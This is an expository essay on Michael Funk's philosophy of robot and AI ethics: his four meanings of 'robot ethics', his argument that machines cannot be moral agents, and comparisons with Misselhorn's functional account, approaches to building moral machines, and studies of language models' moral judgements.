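# Michael Funk on the limits and methods of machine ethics

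## Funk's project and the four meanings of robot ethics

Machine ethics is the project of giving machines the capacity to make moral decisions. In *Programmierte Moral* ("Programmed Morality"), Misselhorn (2018) defines it as developing an ethics for machines, as opposed to an ethics for humans who deal with machines. Whether any computer could act morally depends on what makes something a moral agent, meaning a being that can act morally rightly or wrongly and that others can hold responsible for its actions. A competent adult is a moral agent, but a newborn is not, even though people can wrong a newborn.

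Michael Funk, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna, denies that machines can be moral agents and holds that people remain responsible for them. Much of his work addresses a prior question, which is what "robot ethics" means. He distinguishes four different meanings that people can use when they argue about it.

Funk came to the subject through the humanities and has since moved towards computer science. He studied philosophy, German philology and history at TU Dresden, worked there until 2015 and took up a post at Vienna's chair of Philosophy of Media and Technology in February 2016, according to an older University of Vienna profile, *Michael Funk*. The university's philosophy of technology group now lists him as a former member, and the university lists his *What is the Role of Personal Knowledge in Social Robotics* (2025) under Cooperative Systems, a computer science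 group. In the summer semester of 2026 he taught AI ethics, applied ethics and technology assessment, and a course on computer science and society, according to the university's page *Dr. Michael Funk, B.A. M.A*.

His project centres on the book *Roboter- und KI-Ethik* ("Robot and AI Ethics", 2022), volume 1 of the series "Grundlagen der Technikethik" ("Foundations of the Ethics of Technology"). Volume 2 covers applied ethics and the evaluation of technology, and volume 3, Funk's *Computer und Gesellschaft* (2023), covers robots and AI as social challenges. Two 2024 essays extend the argument to chatbots, the EU's AI Act and posthumanism. His 2025 publications include the paper on social robotics, a study of smart-meter data sharing (listed on the csauthors.net page *Michael Funk*), and an essay on media education, *Zwischen KI-Monopol, schwarzem Feminismus und rettender Kritik*.

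### The language-critical method

Funk set out the four meanings in *What Is Robot Ethics? …And Can It Be Standardized?*, a paper for the Robophilosophy conference of August 2020. He examines what people in the English- and German-language debates concretely mean by "robot ethics", rather than proposing a definition of his own. From their use of the term and the stock expressions of the debate, he reconstructs two levels and four meanings. He calls this approach language-critical, meaning that it examines how people use a term before arguing about what it names.

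In *Nichtwissen ist Macht!* ("Not-Knowing Is Power!"), Funk notes that "intelligence" in American English can mean information processing, as in the name of the CIA, or intelligent behaviour. The German "Künstliche Intelligenz" suggests only the behaviour, so a label for a mixed collection of data techniques comes to suggest the artificial reproduction of human abilities. Funk would rather speak of "technical information processing". He makes a similar point about the "training" of a machine-learning model. The word is a metaphor for a technological procedure that runs over hundreds of thousands of data records until the model reaches an optimum, which is not how a child learns.

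Such an analysis removes a reason for believing in thinking machines that came only from the word, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. The German translation also can't explain much of the wider debate, since Alan Turing asked in English in 1950 whether machines can think.

Funk has applied the same procedure to broader terms. Funk (2024) begins *Zwischen AI Act und Posthumanismus* ("Between the AI Act and Posthumanism") by conceding that neither AI nor ethics is a single thing. In the 2025 essay, he objects to making "the" Enlightenment, in the singular, the guiding principle of digital ethics, and asks which of several historical enlightenments people mean when they attack or defend it.

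The method has roots in methodical constructivism, a German school that formed around Paul Lorenzen and Wilhelm Kamlah in Erlangen in the 1960s. Its members tried to rebuild scientific vocabulary step by step from practices that people already master, so that no step relies on a word explained only later. Peter Janich developed this into methodical culturalism, which stresses that such practices are cultural achievements with a history. For example, somebody has to know how to make a straight edge before anyone can measure a length. Funk spoke about both schools at a 2017 conference (University of Vienna, *Talks*). He and A. Fritzsche also wrote a 2021 handbook chapter on engineering practice from the perspective of these schools (University of Vienna, *Publications*). Ludwig Wittgenstein is another influence. In *Wittgenstein as a Philosopher of Technology*, Coeckelbergh and Funk read the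 *Philosophical Investigations* and *On Certainty* for insight into how using language relates to using technology.

Starting from usage helps identify disputes in which the two sides are answering different questions. But a whole community can use a phrase fluently and still be wrong about the world. If people talk about machines that act morally, that establishes a meaning of "robot ethics", but not whether any machine acts morally.

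### Morality, ethics and code

Funk distinguishes between morality, ethics and written codes, which makes the four meanings easier to follow. In everyday speech, people mix the three together and can call the same act "unethical", "immoral" or "against the code of conduct".

Funk uses "morality" to mean habitual ways of acting, which can differ greatly between human groups. He expressly includes numb fanaticism, and even the custom of denying that morality is possible, so the word does not imply approval.

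Ethics is reflection on such habits, and it takes several forms. Moral science is the search for reasons why something is good in itself and not merely useful. Applied ethics deals with practical cases without first requiring agreement on theoretical foundations. Funk also counts the art of living as ethics, meaning the practical wisdom of living happily, alone and with others, which was a central concern in antiquity and in traditions outside Europe. Many modern readers would leave out this third form, which brings ethics closer to the lived habits it reflects on.

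A code is a set of norms that somebody has put into explicit words. Funk's examples are the Hippocratic oath and the Ten Commandments. Much moral know-how never takes this form, because people express it in customs and rituals.

Funk illustrates the differences with fallacies, such as inferring how things ought to be from how they are. A student can memorize the definition of a fallacy, and a trained philosopher can find the fallacy in a text and correct it. Noticing it in an everyday quarrel, and then avoiding it or calmly letting it pass because little is at stake, takes a different ability. Funk connects this with a contrast between acting and speaking about acting, and cites Janich for the related distinction between linguistic and non-linguistic actions. Moral science is speech about the good, which does not replace good action. Metaethics, the formal study of moral language, is speech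 about that speech, so it is one step further from what people do.

### Four meanings

The 2022 book gives each meaning of "robot and AI ethics" its own chapter, after an introduction.

Chapter 2 presents robot and AI ethics as a philosophical discipline in which people think about robots. Funk places the discipline in an ideal family tree of the sciences, then discusses the interdisciplinary tasks that mark the tree's limits and what he calls cultural "background radiation".

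Chapter 3 is about machines that act morally. It covers living robots, "robocentrism", the relation between nature and culture, and finally what morality is. Chapter 4 is about machines that argue ethically. Funk explains what ethics is and introduces three families of theory. Deontologists judge acts by duties, utilitarians judge them by their consequences for everyone's welfare, and discourse ethicists look for norms that everyone concerned could accept in free discussion. He then discusses criteria for ethical theories, fallacies and the place of empirical findings.

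Chapter 5 concerns the rules and laws that machines must follow. Its two examples are the code of conduct that the VDI, the association of German engineers, wrote for people who build things, and the laws of robotics that the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov wrote for robots. Chapter 6 brings all four meanings together in applications such as technology assessment, the systematic study of a technology's likely effects on the people who live with it.

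This plan repeats the threefold distinction. In the chapter on moral action, Funk asks what morality is; in the chapter on argument, what ethics is; and in the chapter on rules, what a code is. Someone who used "moral" and "ethical" as synonyms would have no reason to separate chapters 3 and 4.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* has a coarser division. It separates AI systems as objects, meaning tools that people make and use, from AI systems as subjects, with an ethics for the systems themselves. The discipline of chapter 2 would include everything on the object side. Moral action and ethical argument belong on the subject side, and rules for machines fall on either side, depending on whether they are meant for the engineer or the robot. Funk's two levels need not match this division. His scheme can also be confused with the one in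 Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, which has four parts too. Moor sorts machines by the ways in which they could be moral, while Funk sorts uses of the phrase "robot ethics", all four of which can apply to a single machine.

In the titles of chapters 3 and 4, Funk asks both whether machines *can* ("können") act morally or argue ethically and whether they *may* ("dürfen"). The first question is about capacity and the second about permission, so answering one doesn't settle the other. The fact that engineers can build a machine that decides about medication is no reason to let it decide, and to think otherwise is to infer an "ought" from an "is". The opposite inference also fails, because a hospital may have excellent reasons to want a machine with moral judgement even if no machine is capable of it.

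What the question about permission means depends on whether machines can act morally. If they could, we could ask what they are allowed to do. Otherwise, the question is whether people may build devices that imitate moral decisions, and whether they may hand decisions over to such devices. A reader who accepts Funk's denial of machine agency still has to answer those questions.

Misselhorn asks a similar double question in a subtitle, "Können und sollen Maschinen ethisch handeln?" (Can and should machines act ethically?). "Should" requires a positive reason to build such machines, while "may" requires only the absence of an objection. The phrase "act ethically" also combines terms that Funk keeps separate, since in his vocabulary one acts morally and argues ethically.

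### One sentence about a care robot

The following example is not Funk's, though he has lectured on robots in nursing care. Suppose a care home buys a robot that reminds residents to eat, drink and take their medicine, and raises an alarm if someone has not moved for some time. Misselhorn lists the decisions such a system involves: how often and how insistently to remind residents, and when to inform relatives or call the medical service. The manufacturer writes in its brochure, "This care robot is ethical."

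If "ethical" refers to the discipline, the manufacturer is claiming that people have examined the use of this robot and found it defensible. This claim can apply even to a robot as simple as an alarm clock. The evidence for it consists of arguments and facts about the home, such as whether the residents agree to the monitoring, and whether the robot gives the nurses more time for conversation or the home uses it to employ fewer nurses. A gap in the reasoning counts against the claim, and so does a resident who finds the tenth reminder of the day humiliating.

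The claim that a robot acts morally is much bolder. It means that when the robot lets a resident refuse a glass of water, the robot itself does right and deserves the credit. A year of good decisions would be relevant evidence, and it might be enough for someone who asks only for reliably good conduct. It would not be enough under the definition of a moral agent given above, which also requires that others can hold the robot responsible. If an alarm fails and the family turns to the home and the manufacturer, and nobody thinks to blame the robot, that is some evidence against the claim, though limited, because habits of blaming can change and may be mistaken.

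If the manufacturer means ethical argument, the robot would have to give reasons for calling the daughter, weigh the resident's wish to be left alone against the danger of a fall, and respond to an objection it has not met before. It would count against the robot if its reasons reversed when the nurse rephrased the question, or if they were unconnected with what triggered the call. By Funk's account, a machine has the best prospects on this reading. Funk writes that moral science and metaethics are especially easy to replace by techniques such as machine learning, and warns that academic philosophers who reduce their subject to formal theory turn it into an "ethical automaton", which a capable machine would then rightly replace. A robot might therefore argue well about care without ever performing a moral act, so showing that it argues well does not show that it is a moral agent.

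On the last reading, the robot complies with rules, such as giving no more than three reminders an hour and calling for help after a fixed period without movement. An inspector can check this claim against the log, and a single breach refutes it. But the rules may be bad, so a robot that follows them perfectly may still fail the examination that the discipline calls for. This is the easiest of the four claims for a manufacturer to document, but a family reading the brochure may well take the same sentence as a promise that the robot will look after their mother as a conscientious nurse would.

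## Why Funk denies that machines can be moral agents

Funk makes his case mainly in *Nichtwissen ist Macht!* and adds to it in *Zwischen AI Act und Posthumanismus*, which he wrote as a sequel. Both essays also deal with education, politics and regulation, so the argument comes in pieces. Put in order, it runs roughly as follows:

1. What people call artificial intelligence is technical information processing.
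2. Information processing is not communication. A chatbot reproduces patterns of human speech, but it does not speak to anyone.
3. Acting morally depends on personal knowledge, which people acquire from one another through example and practice and cannot fully put into words.
4. Only beings who live a bodily life with others can have this knowledge. Machines can at most simulate part of it.
5. So machines cannot be moral agents, and the people who make and use them remain responsible.

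The fourth premise is partly a reconstruction. Funk states that machines cannot live moral knowledge, but the reason has to be inferred from his scattered remarks about living bodies.

### Chatbots and radios

The first premise excludes very little, because a system that processes information might do other things as well, and many scientists describe the human brain as an information processor. The argument does not separate machines from people until the second premise.

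Funk supports this denial by comparing chatbots with radios. A radio transmits human speech, and nobody thinks the radio itself is talking. Funk thinks large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, create the illusion of talking because they have a better interface. In his view, people are still speaking to people through a newer medium. The chatbot reproduces patterns from earlier human communication, without which a computer could not produce any signals that we would recognise as language. He concludes that chatbots and radios differ only in degree as far as meaningful communication is concerned.

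Training data fit this view, because people produced the texts and images with their own value judgments and prejudices, and the prejudices reappear in the model's output. In the sequel, Funk grants that technology has something like an ethics in a figurative sense, because it embodies its makers' values. A bot can therefore carry moral content without performing a moral act, as a printed sermon does.

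The comparison rests on Janich's methodical culturalism. Funk and Coeckelbergh (2020), in *(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics*, report his view that technical systems cannot, even in principle, replace human communicative competence. That competence is part of intentional action in situations that the participants see from several perspectives, and it includes gestures and other unspoken interaction. Technical transmission only moves disembodied information. A telephone line can carry the words "You should drink something", but a nurse who says them to a resident after he has had a bad night is making a request of him, and he can ask her what she is worried about.

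The radio comparison works less well for sentences that nobody has said before. If a radio broadcasts a flood warning, somebody issued the warning. If a chatbot composes a new answer, perhaps nobody meant that sentence. The company did not write it, and the people whose texts went into the training data were not addressing this user. Funk could reply that somebody put the bot into operation and is responsible for what it says. That seems right, but a person can be responsible for an utterance without having made it.

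A child, like a model, can only learn a language from earlier human speech, yet the child ends up speaking for itself. Dependence on that speech does not settle the matter either, so Funk needs to identify a difference between how a child and a model acquire language.

### What people know but cannot say

He looks for that difference in the work of Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who turned to philosophy. Polanyi's *Personal Knowledge* appeared in 1958, two years after the Dartmouth conference that gave artificial intelligence its name, and Funk reads him as a critical witness of the field's first years. Polanyi's best-known sentence, from a later book, is "we can know more than we can tell". In an abstract for a 2024 conference, which appears on Aarhus University's *Methodology* page, Funk treats personal and tacit knowledge as synonyms and says that in ethics such knowledge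 is close to wisdom or to phronesis, Aristotle's word for practical judgement.

Polanyi held that nobody can teach a skill by prescription. A master passes it to an apprentice by example, so it spreads only through personal contact and is lost when everyone who has it dies. Funk mentions the goldsmiths of pre-Columbian South America, whose techniques are largely lost because European seafarers took the gold and destroyed the cultures that had produced it. The sciences also depend on skills learned by example. Students of chemistry, biology and medicine spend long periods in practical training, which Polanyi took as evidence that the art of knowing cannot be spelled out in textbooks.

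Polanyi also moved from skills to morals. He counted customs and laws among the things that people know how to use without being able to specify their content. In the eighteenth century, he wrote, the doctrines of political freedom spread from England to France and then around the world, but the art of exercising that freedom did not, because people could learn it only through a tradition. Funk adds from his own experience that somebody who acquired their personal knowledge under a socialist one-party dictatorship does not immediately flourish once liberal laws are in force. He suspects that the learning takes several generations.

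Funk concludes from this, adapting Polanyi's sentence, that "we know morally more than we can ethically say" (translated). He means that the lived habits of morality contain more than ethical reflection can put into words. The nurse may know that one more reminder would humiliate the resident without being able to state the rule she is following.

The historical example is good evidence that correct rules are not enough, but it doesn't show that the personal knowledge they leave out is morally good. Funk asks whether reprehensible ways of life have developed personal knowledge of their own. Presumably they have, since a practised swindler reads people very well. This doesn't weaken Funk's denial that machines can be moral agents, because a swindler is a moral agent too. But it means that the personal knowledge in a tradition doesn't show that the tradition is good, so people still need explicit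 argument to decide which traditions to follow and which to resist.

Funk pictures all this as an iceberg, with explicit knowledge as the small visible tip and personal knowledge as the large base. The breadth of the base represents what he calls knowledge diversity I, the variety of moral ways of life and arts of living. Funk says people acquire it through imitation, ritual, trial and error, dealing with emotions and bodily impulses, and repeated success in getting along with others. The height of the iceberg represents knowledge diversity II, the variety of forms of knowledge that ethics uses, from unspoken skill at the bottom, through the handling of individual cases and familiarity with ethical theories, to metaethics at the top. The second diversity includes the first, since living people do ethics.

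Success also means something different at the tip than at the base. A statement in formal logic can be true because of its form alone, whereas personal knowledge is demonstrated by successful action. Funk worries that a society that looks only at the tip will let the base decline. He calls the base "critical infrastructure" for democracies, comparable to what a state protects for its security.

Funk writes that machines can at most partly simulate knowledge diversity I and cannot authentically live it. He describes this as a limit of AI in principle, so better engineering would not remove it.

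### Starting from human practice

Funk distinguishes two kinds of anthropocentrism in response to the possible objection that "authentically live" merely expresses a preference for humans. As a worldview, anthropocentrism puts humans at the centre of everything that matters. Funk criticises its dogmatic form, together with Eurocentrism and male-centred thinking. Methodical anthropocentrism is the claim that ethics has to begin with human speakers and human practice, and it is compatible with caring about animals or forests. Even the theorist Karen Barad, who wants to leave human-centred thought behind, is a human scientist writing in a human language to change other people's habits of thought.

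Funk devotes a chapter to this starting point in volume 2 of his series, *Angewandte Ethik und Technikbewertung* (2022). The chapter ends with a counter-test, in which he asks what advocates tacitly presuppose when they call a machine moral. This makes the advocates explain their position, whereas normally critics have to name something that machines lack, which gets harder with each new system.

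A general claim in the 2024 sequel fits this test: moral philosophy and metaethics already presuppose lived moral knowledge. In the care home, the test might start with engineers announcing that their robot makes moral decisions about when to call a doctor. To build it, people had to pick out examples of good decisions and judge whether the robot's own were good. They learned to make such judgements among other people, long before they wrote any software. The engineers' announcement also makes sense only to listeners who know how to praise and blame.

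So nobody can recognise a moral machine without drawing on human moral competence. This is a strong point against anyone who expects a machine to supply a neutral morality, free of human judgement. It is much weaker evidence that a machine could never acquire moral competence, because the human kind can come first in the order of explanation without remaining the only kind. People had to make the first straight edges by hand, for example, but precision tools now cut straighter edges than any hand can.

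### The objection from machine learning

In the 1970s, critics such as Hubert Dreyfus and Joseph Weizenbaum argued that computers calculate better than people but cannot replace bodily and sensory skills. At that time, programmers mostly wrote out the rules a system followed, so they could not program a skill that nobody could put into words. Funk admits that this argument now seems long obsolete, given machine learning, social robots and industrial robots that work alongside people.

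In a learning system, the numbers that training adjusts can capture regularities that nobody has stated, not even the developers. A care robot trained on recordings of thousands of conversations could learn to tell from pauses and tone of voice when another reminder will upset a resident, even though the nurse cannot explain her own timing. So the fact that moral knowledge is tacit does not by itself prevent machines from acquiring it.

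Polanyi offers some support for this objection. In a passage that Funk quotes, Polanyi says that connoisseurship persists in science and technology only because nobody has yet managed to replace it with measurable grading. The word "yet" suggests that the boundary moves. In *Rise of the Machine*, Lowney (2026) draws on Polanyi without defending one fixed line. For Lowney, life, skills, language, reason, society and morality are all achievements that bring new degrees of freedom and new risks, and what makes humans special has "different forms and degrees of expression". Lowney can therefore leave open whether a machine can perform achievements of tacit knowing.

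Funk replies that human knowledge differs from machine processing in kind, not in degree. He lists intuition, creativity, perceptual skill, bodily craft and imagination as examples of what machines lack. He calls these forms of knowledge non-digital, by which he means that they are not propositional and that formal logic cannot decide them.

That explanation doesn't help him much, because whether people can put a skill into words is a separate question from whether an algorithm can perform it. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can give the correct yes-or-no answer in every case. The standard example is whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop running, a problem anyone can state in a sentence. People find it hard to say how they recognise a handwritten "7", but computers do it easily, using trained models whose numbers are not propositions either.

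Funk also answers the objection more directly. Polanyi wrote that a society has to submit to tradition if it wants to preserve its personal knowledge. Funk says that, to be consistent, one would have to add that training data subject machine learning to a tradition too, but that the result is information, not personal knowledge. This concedes a lot, because it means the machine learns from a tradition as the apprentice does. Funk then needs to explain why the apprentice gains personal knowledge from the tradition while the machine gains only information. If "personal" means only that the learner took the skill from a tradition and cannot state it, a trained model nearly qualifies. If it means that the knowledge belongs to a person, Funk assumes what he set out to show.

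Polanyi's work supports a better reading. *Knowing your robot*, an essay on Polanyi's programme in the age of AI, stresses the person's active involvement and the role of commitment. Funk quotes a similar passage in which Polanyi describes intellectual commitment as a responsible decision and an act of hope, made in a situation that one did not choose. An apprentice nurse who adopts her teacher's way of handling a frightened patient does more than repeat a pattern. She relies on it, and if she discovers that it was wrong, she has to go on working with the people she treated badly. Nothing comparable is at stake for a model when its outputs are wrong. This would be a difference of kind, but one that depends on what a being can commit and lose rather than on whether its knowledge is tacit.

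### Living bodies and technical autonomy

The argument therefore depends on the premise that moral knowledge requires a living body and a life with others. Funk explains this premise with a German distinction between *Körper*, the measurable physical body, and *Leib*, the body as lived and felt. Engineers who speak of "embodied AI" mostly mean a robot's physical body, with its sensors and motors, in a particular environment. On Funk's view, such a robot is still processing digital information. The nurse, by contrast, knows thirst and shame from her own life. In the Aarhus abstract, Funk adds that human bodies are fragile and that the knowledge people share may be even more vulnerable.

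Responsibility plausibly has something to do with having a living body and emotions. When people blame someone, they usually expect the person to feel the reproach and to care about losing their trust. But Funk asserts this connection more than he argues for it. His central thesis in both essays is that AI ethics is *for* bodily, emotional beings who live in communities. That thesis concerns whom ethics serves, not who can act morally. A newborn has a living body but is not a moral agent, so a living body is not sufficient for moral agency. To show that it is necessary, Funk would have to explain why nobody could be responsible without one. In the sequel, he quotes the philosopher of technology Hans Lenk, who wrote in 1994 that a computer system does not become a fully responsible moral person just by having enough capacity to learn. The quotation restates Funk's conclusion on Lenk's authority,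 without giving an argument for it.

Funk's contrast between simulating and living a practice is also more convincing where moral agency involves being answerable than where it involves only good judgement. Working out which resident needs help first may be more like addition, since a simulated addition still produces the right sum. Remorse, and answering to a family for a mistake, look more like a storm, which leaves everyone dry when it is only simulated.

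Funk's requirement of a shared life is also open to challenge. At the session where Funk presented his paper, the philosopher Daniel Estrada proposed that understanding is a participatory activity that characteristically involves several agents. According to the abstract on the Aarhus University page, this account can handle self-driving cars and language models. If understanding consists largely in taking part, a machine that people include in their activities might partly meet Funk's condition without having a living body. Funk would need to say what participation requires beyond being useful in a joint activity.

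Funk and Coeckelbergh had already considered how far a machine could move towards independence. They separate two uses of the word "autonomy". In the normative use, which they connect with Kant, an autonomous being is free in its actions. In the descriptive use, engineers report how much of a task a device performs without human energy, movement or control. The paper sorts tools into six forms on this basis:

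| Form of tool | What the tool contributes | What people contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Handcraft, such as a hand axe | Its material form | Energy, movement, aims and monitoring |
| Machine and automat, such as a weaving machine | Energy and some routine | Problem-solving, aims and monitoring |
| Embedded technical autonomy, such as a social robot that answers an unexpected remark | Some problem-solving in unforeseen situations | Aims, monitoring and intervention |
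| Technical semi-autonomy, such as a social robot that builds user profiles | Problem-solving and some of its own aims | Monitoring and intervention |
| Autonomy (hypothetical) | All the sensory and cognitive capacities of a human body | Nothing that the tool depends on |

A semi-autonomous robot might register that its user often forgets his door key and start memory games with him on its own initiative. In the descriptive sense, the robot has set itself an aim. But to conclude that it is free, or that it deserves thanks for its concern, would again infer an "ought" from an "is". Separating the descriptive sense from the normative one blocks the common inference from "autonomous" robots to responsible ones, without any premise about living bodies.

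But according to the paper, a tool becomes more autonomous in the descriptive sense as it takes over more features of human bodily action. Funk and Coeckelbergh do not expect the last form on this scale in the foreseeable future, calling it "science fiction, but not totally inconceivable". They suggest that if it were built, people might have to stop calling it a tool. They also endorse Janich's view that technical systems can never, in principle, replace human communicative competence. The two positions are compatible if a fully autonomous artificial being would no longer count as a technical system. Funk's denial would then apply to machines that remain tools, but not to an artificial being with a living body and a life among others.

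## The case for moral machines and the posthumanist challenge

Funk's argument that machines cannot be moral agents depends on the claim that moral agency requires a living body and a life shared with others. Two groups do not rely on that claim. Machine ethicists ask what a system must be able to do to make moral decisions, and then try to build one that can. Posthumanists deny that only humans have ever had agency.

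Neither group is responding to Funk. He replied to the posthumanists in his 2024 essay on the AI Act but did not cite Catrin Misselhorn, whose account of machine agency is the most direct alternative to his. Finding out whether his objections succeed against her account requires comparing their texts.

### Agency by degrees

Misselhorn sets two conditions for agency, as Loh explains in *Roboterethik* ("Robot Ethics"), an overview of the field. An agent must initiate its own behaviour and act for reasons.

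An agent's action can be determined and still count as self-initiated, as long as the determining factors lie within the agent and the agent has some control over them. A care robot that a nurse steers by remote control fails this condition, while one that works out from its own sensor readings when to speak meets it to some degree. How the agent came by its reasons is secondary. Loh suggests that one could describe programming as a hard form of upbringing, and upbringing as a very soft form of programming. Funk could hardly accept this, since it matters a great deal to him that people acquire moral knowledge from one another.

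The second condition needs an account of reasons. A common account, going back to David Hume, says that a reason combines a belief with an attitude in favour of something. A nurse calls the doctor because she wants a resident to recover and believes that he has a fever. A robot may have no beliefs or wishes in this sense, but it could have one internal state that registers the resident's temperature and another that ranks his recovery above the alternatives. Together, these states could lead it to call the doctor. On a functional account, states that function as beliefs and wishes are enough for having a reason.

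Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen developed this idea of functional equivalence in *Moral Machines* (2009). They argue that a computer can represent emotions without having any, and may function as if it understood symbols without understanding them as people do. According to Loh, they measure moral agency on two scales, autonomy and sensitivity to values. Machines low on both have "operational morality". Their designers and users keep full control, and the machines only extend their designers' values. Machines that can assess and respond to moral challenges by themselves have "functional morality". One example is MedEthEx, an advisory program that applies principles of biomedical ethics.

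Loh also counts the robot Cog as a weak case of functional morality. Cog discovered by trial and error that a toy car rolls when pushed from the front or back but not from the side, and nobody had programmed it to find this out. The example is not very convincing, because knowing how toy cars roll has nothing to do with morality, and a machine can become more independent without becoming more sensitive to values.

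Misselhorn (2018), in *Grundfragen der Maschinenethik* ("Basic Questions of Machine Ethics"), answers the common objection that the programmer makes the moral decision, not the machine, by pointing out that chess programs play far better than the people who wrote them. AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go, started with only the rules and improved by playing against itself. Its developers could not have chosen its moves, because they didn't know what they would be. This is a good reply to the claim that every decision of a machine is really a human one. But Go has rules that define winning. No comparable rules define what it means to treat a frail man well, so people would have to supply a standard before a machine could improve by it.

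Misselhorn doesn't claim that functional agents are the equals of people, because full moral agency also requires consciousness, free will and self-reflection. Machines lack these and so cannot bear responsibility. She describes her position as a middle way. Engineers can give machines a functional capacity for moral decisions, but this doesn't imply that humans are only moral machines.

Loh adds a further limit. People form wishes about their own wishes, as when a smoker wants to stop wanting cigarettes, and it is hard to imagine a functional equivalent in machines. Loh therefore expects machines to match people in acting on the weightiest reasons, but thinks it will be a long time before they match people in choosing their own ultimate ends or examining their own principles.

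### Putting morality into a machine

Machine ethicists distinguish three methods. In a top-down approach, programmers give the system principles, such as Kant's categorical imperative or the utilitarian rule of maximising total benefit, and the system derives what to do in each case. Loh points out that a very abstract principle may yield no instruction for the situation at hand, while many concrete rules are easier to apply but more likely to conflict.

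In a bottom-up approach, the system learns from cases. One version imitates evolution. Slightly different programs evaluate an ethical case, and the ones that do well recombine and go on to the next case. Another imitates how children grow up among other people. The behaviour of such systems is harder to predict and explain. Hybrid approaches start from a fixed framework of values, which the system adapts to its surroundings by learning.

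In the Lund University doctoral thesis *How to build nice robots*, Stenseke (2025) matches kinds of algorithm to families of ethical theory. "Causal engines" predict outcomes and suit theories that judge acts by their consequences. "Rule-followers" use logic and suit theories of duty. "Moral learners" suit virtue ethics, which is about developing good character through experience. Engineers had hardly tried to implement virtue ethics before this work. Stenseke designed artificial virtuous agents and tested them in a simulated tragedy of the commons, where each user gains by overusing a shared resource until it runs out.

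The thesis is also critical of the project of building moral machines. Stenseke argues that machines currently lack the flexibility and higher-order rationality that people use to apply an ethical theory well, so a theory alone is a poor basis for a moral machine. Learning doesn't remove the difficulty, because a learning system needs a measure of success, and whoever defines that measure has already answered part of the moral question.

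After first training a large language model on human text, developers often ask people to rank its answers, train a second model to predict these rankings, and use the second model's predictions to adjust the first. Stenseke asks who these people are and whose values their preferences represent. He recommends building moral machines from the bottom up, starting with the particular human practice in which they will operate. Funk also wants ethics to start from human practice, but he draws a very different conclusion about machines.

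### The care system

In *Roboterethik*, a policy paper with the same title as Loh's overview, Misselhorn (2019) considers a system for people who can still make basic decisions about their lives but are too frail to live at home without care. When the system reminds someone to take medicine, it has to weigh the user's self-determination against the risk to their health. When it decides whether to alert relatives, it must also consider the relatives' worry. Constant monitoring also affects privacy. People rank these values differently, so Misselhorn wants the system to weigh them by each user's own moral standards, which makes it a hybrid.

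A toy calculation, which is not Misselhorn's own algorithm, shows how this might work. Suppose the designers choose two values, preventing harm and respecting self-determination, and score the harm of missing a dose and the intrusion of another reminder from 0 to 10. The system multiplies each score by a weight it has learned for the user, and reminds the user only if the harm comes out higher. Missing a heart tablet scores 6 for harm, and a third reminder scores 4 for intrusion. Anna gives both values the same weight, so the system reminds her again (6 against 4). Bruno gives self-determination twice the weight, so the system stays silent (6 against 8). If the tablet is a vitamin with a harm score of 1, the system reminds neither of them.

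The weakness is in how it learns them. If Bruno ignores his reminders because he is depressed, the system may conclude that he values his independence and remind him less often, just when he needs more attention. A good nurse would notice that something was wrong, or ask him. A better system might too, so this is an objection to a crude design and not to the whole project.

The second decision is harder. Suppose Bruno has not moved for an hour. He may be asleep, or he may have fallen. His daughter would want to know at once, but Bruno hates it when people check on him. If he is unconscious, the system cannot ask him, so it has to rely on what it learned earlier. The longer he lies still, the more likely it is that he has fallen, and at some point the danger outweighs the intrusion. That point comes later for Bruno than for Anna, and he could die because of the delay.

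Misselhorn holds that machines should not make decisions about human life and death. She applies this to weapons and self-driving cars, and regards care as a much more suitable field. But a care system that decides how long to wait before calling for help cannot entirely avoid such decisions. The designers could set a maximum wait that the system cannot learn to extend. That seems sensible, but in an emergency their judgement would then override Bruno's.

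Some critics think that such a system needs no morality. Stenseke discusses an argument by Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins, who point out that a heart monitor works well in life-and-death situations without reflecting on right and wrong. It reports to the doctors, who decide what to do. A fall alarm could work in the same way, and Bruno could choose the number of reminders from a menu. This covers a good deal of what Misselhorn wants. Her proposal would help more in situations Bruno didn't foresee when he filled in the menu, such as a new medicine or a night when his daughter is staying. Whether this justifies the extra complexity depends on how well the system judges such cases.

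### Testing the judgement of language models

In 2000 Allen and colleagues proposed a "Moral Turing Test", in which a machine counts as morally competent if people cannot tell its moral judgements from human ones. Language models have done well by similar standards. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reviews one study in which GPT-3.5's ratings of moral scenarios correlated with human ratings at 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. In another, by Dillion and colleagues (2025), participants rated GPT-4o's moral reasoning as slightly more moral, trustworthy and correct than that of a representative American sample and that of an expert ethicist. Much more capable models have come out since.

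These results are good evidence that a machine can produce moral judgements people share and justifications they respect. This fits Funk's view that machines have their best prospects in ethical argument. But ratings measure how good readers think an argument is, and readers can overrate an argument because it is fluent.

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) distinguishes between benchmarks that draw their cases from ethical theories and benchmarks that draw on what people think, including verdicts from a Reddit forum where users judge one another's behaviour. A model that matches those verdicts has learned what the forum's users think, but they may be wrong, and people elsewhere may disagree with them. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that training mostly on English texts can skew models towards the values of Western,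 educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

The wording of the test cases also matters. In the first experiment of *Discerning What Matters* (2025), six language models answered five questions about each of 12 short moral cases. Twenty-two people recruited online answered the same questions, and other participants compared the answers. The researchers also wanted to know how much such a comparison depends on whether a case already picks out the morally relevant facts. A written case might state that a man has refused his tablets since his wife died, but a robot in a care home would have to notice the connection by itself, among thousands of sensor readings and passing remarks.

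A high score on written cases shows competence in judging situations that somebody has already described. It is weaker evidence of the ability to recognize what a situation is about, which is a large part of a good nurse's skill.

In Misselhorn's account, agency depends partly on whether a model has internal states that work like moral beliefs. Some evidence for such states comes from work cited in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, in which researchers used a simple linear method to read "moral foundations", broad categories of moral concern, from a model's internal activity. This makes it less plausible that the model only matches words on the surface. But a model can carry information it doesn't use, so researchers would also have to show that these states influence its decisions. A chatbot that only answers when asked also shows little self-initiated behaviour, though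 the same model would show more if it ran a care robot through the night.

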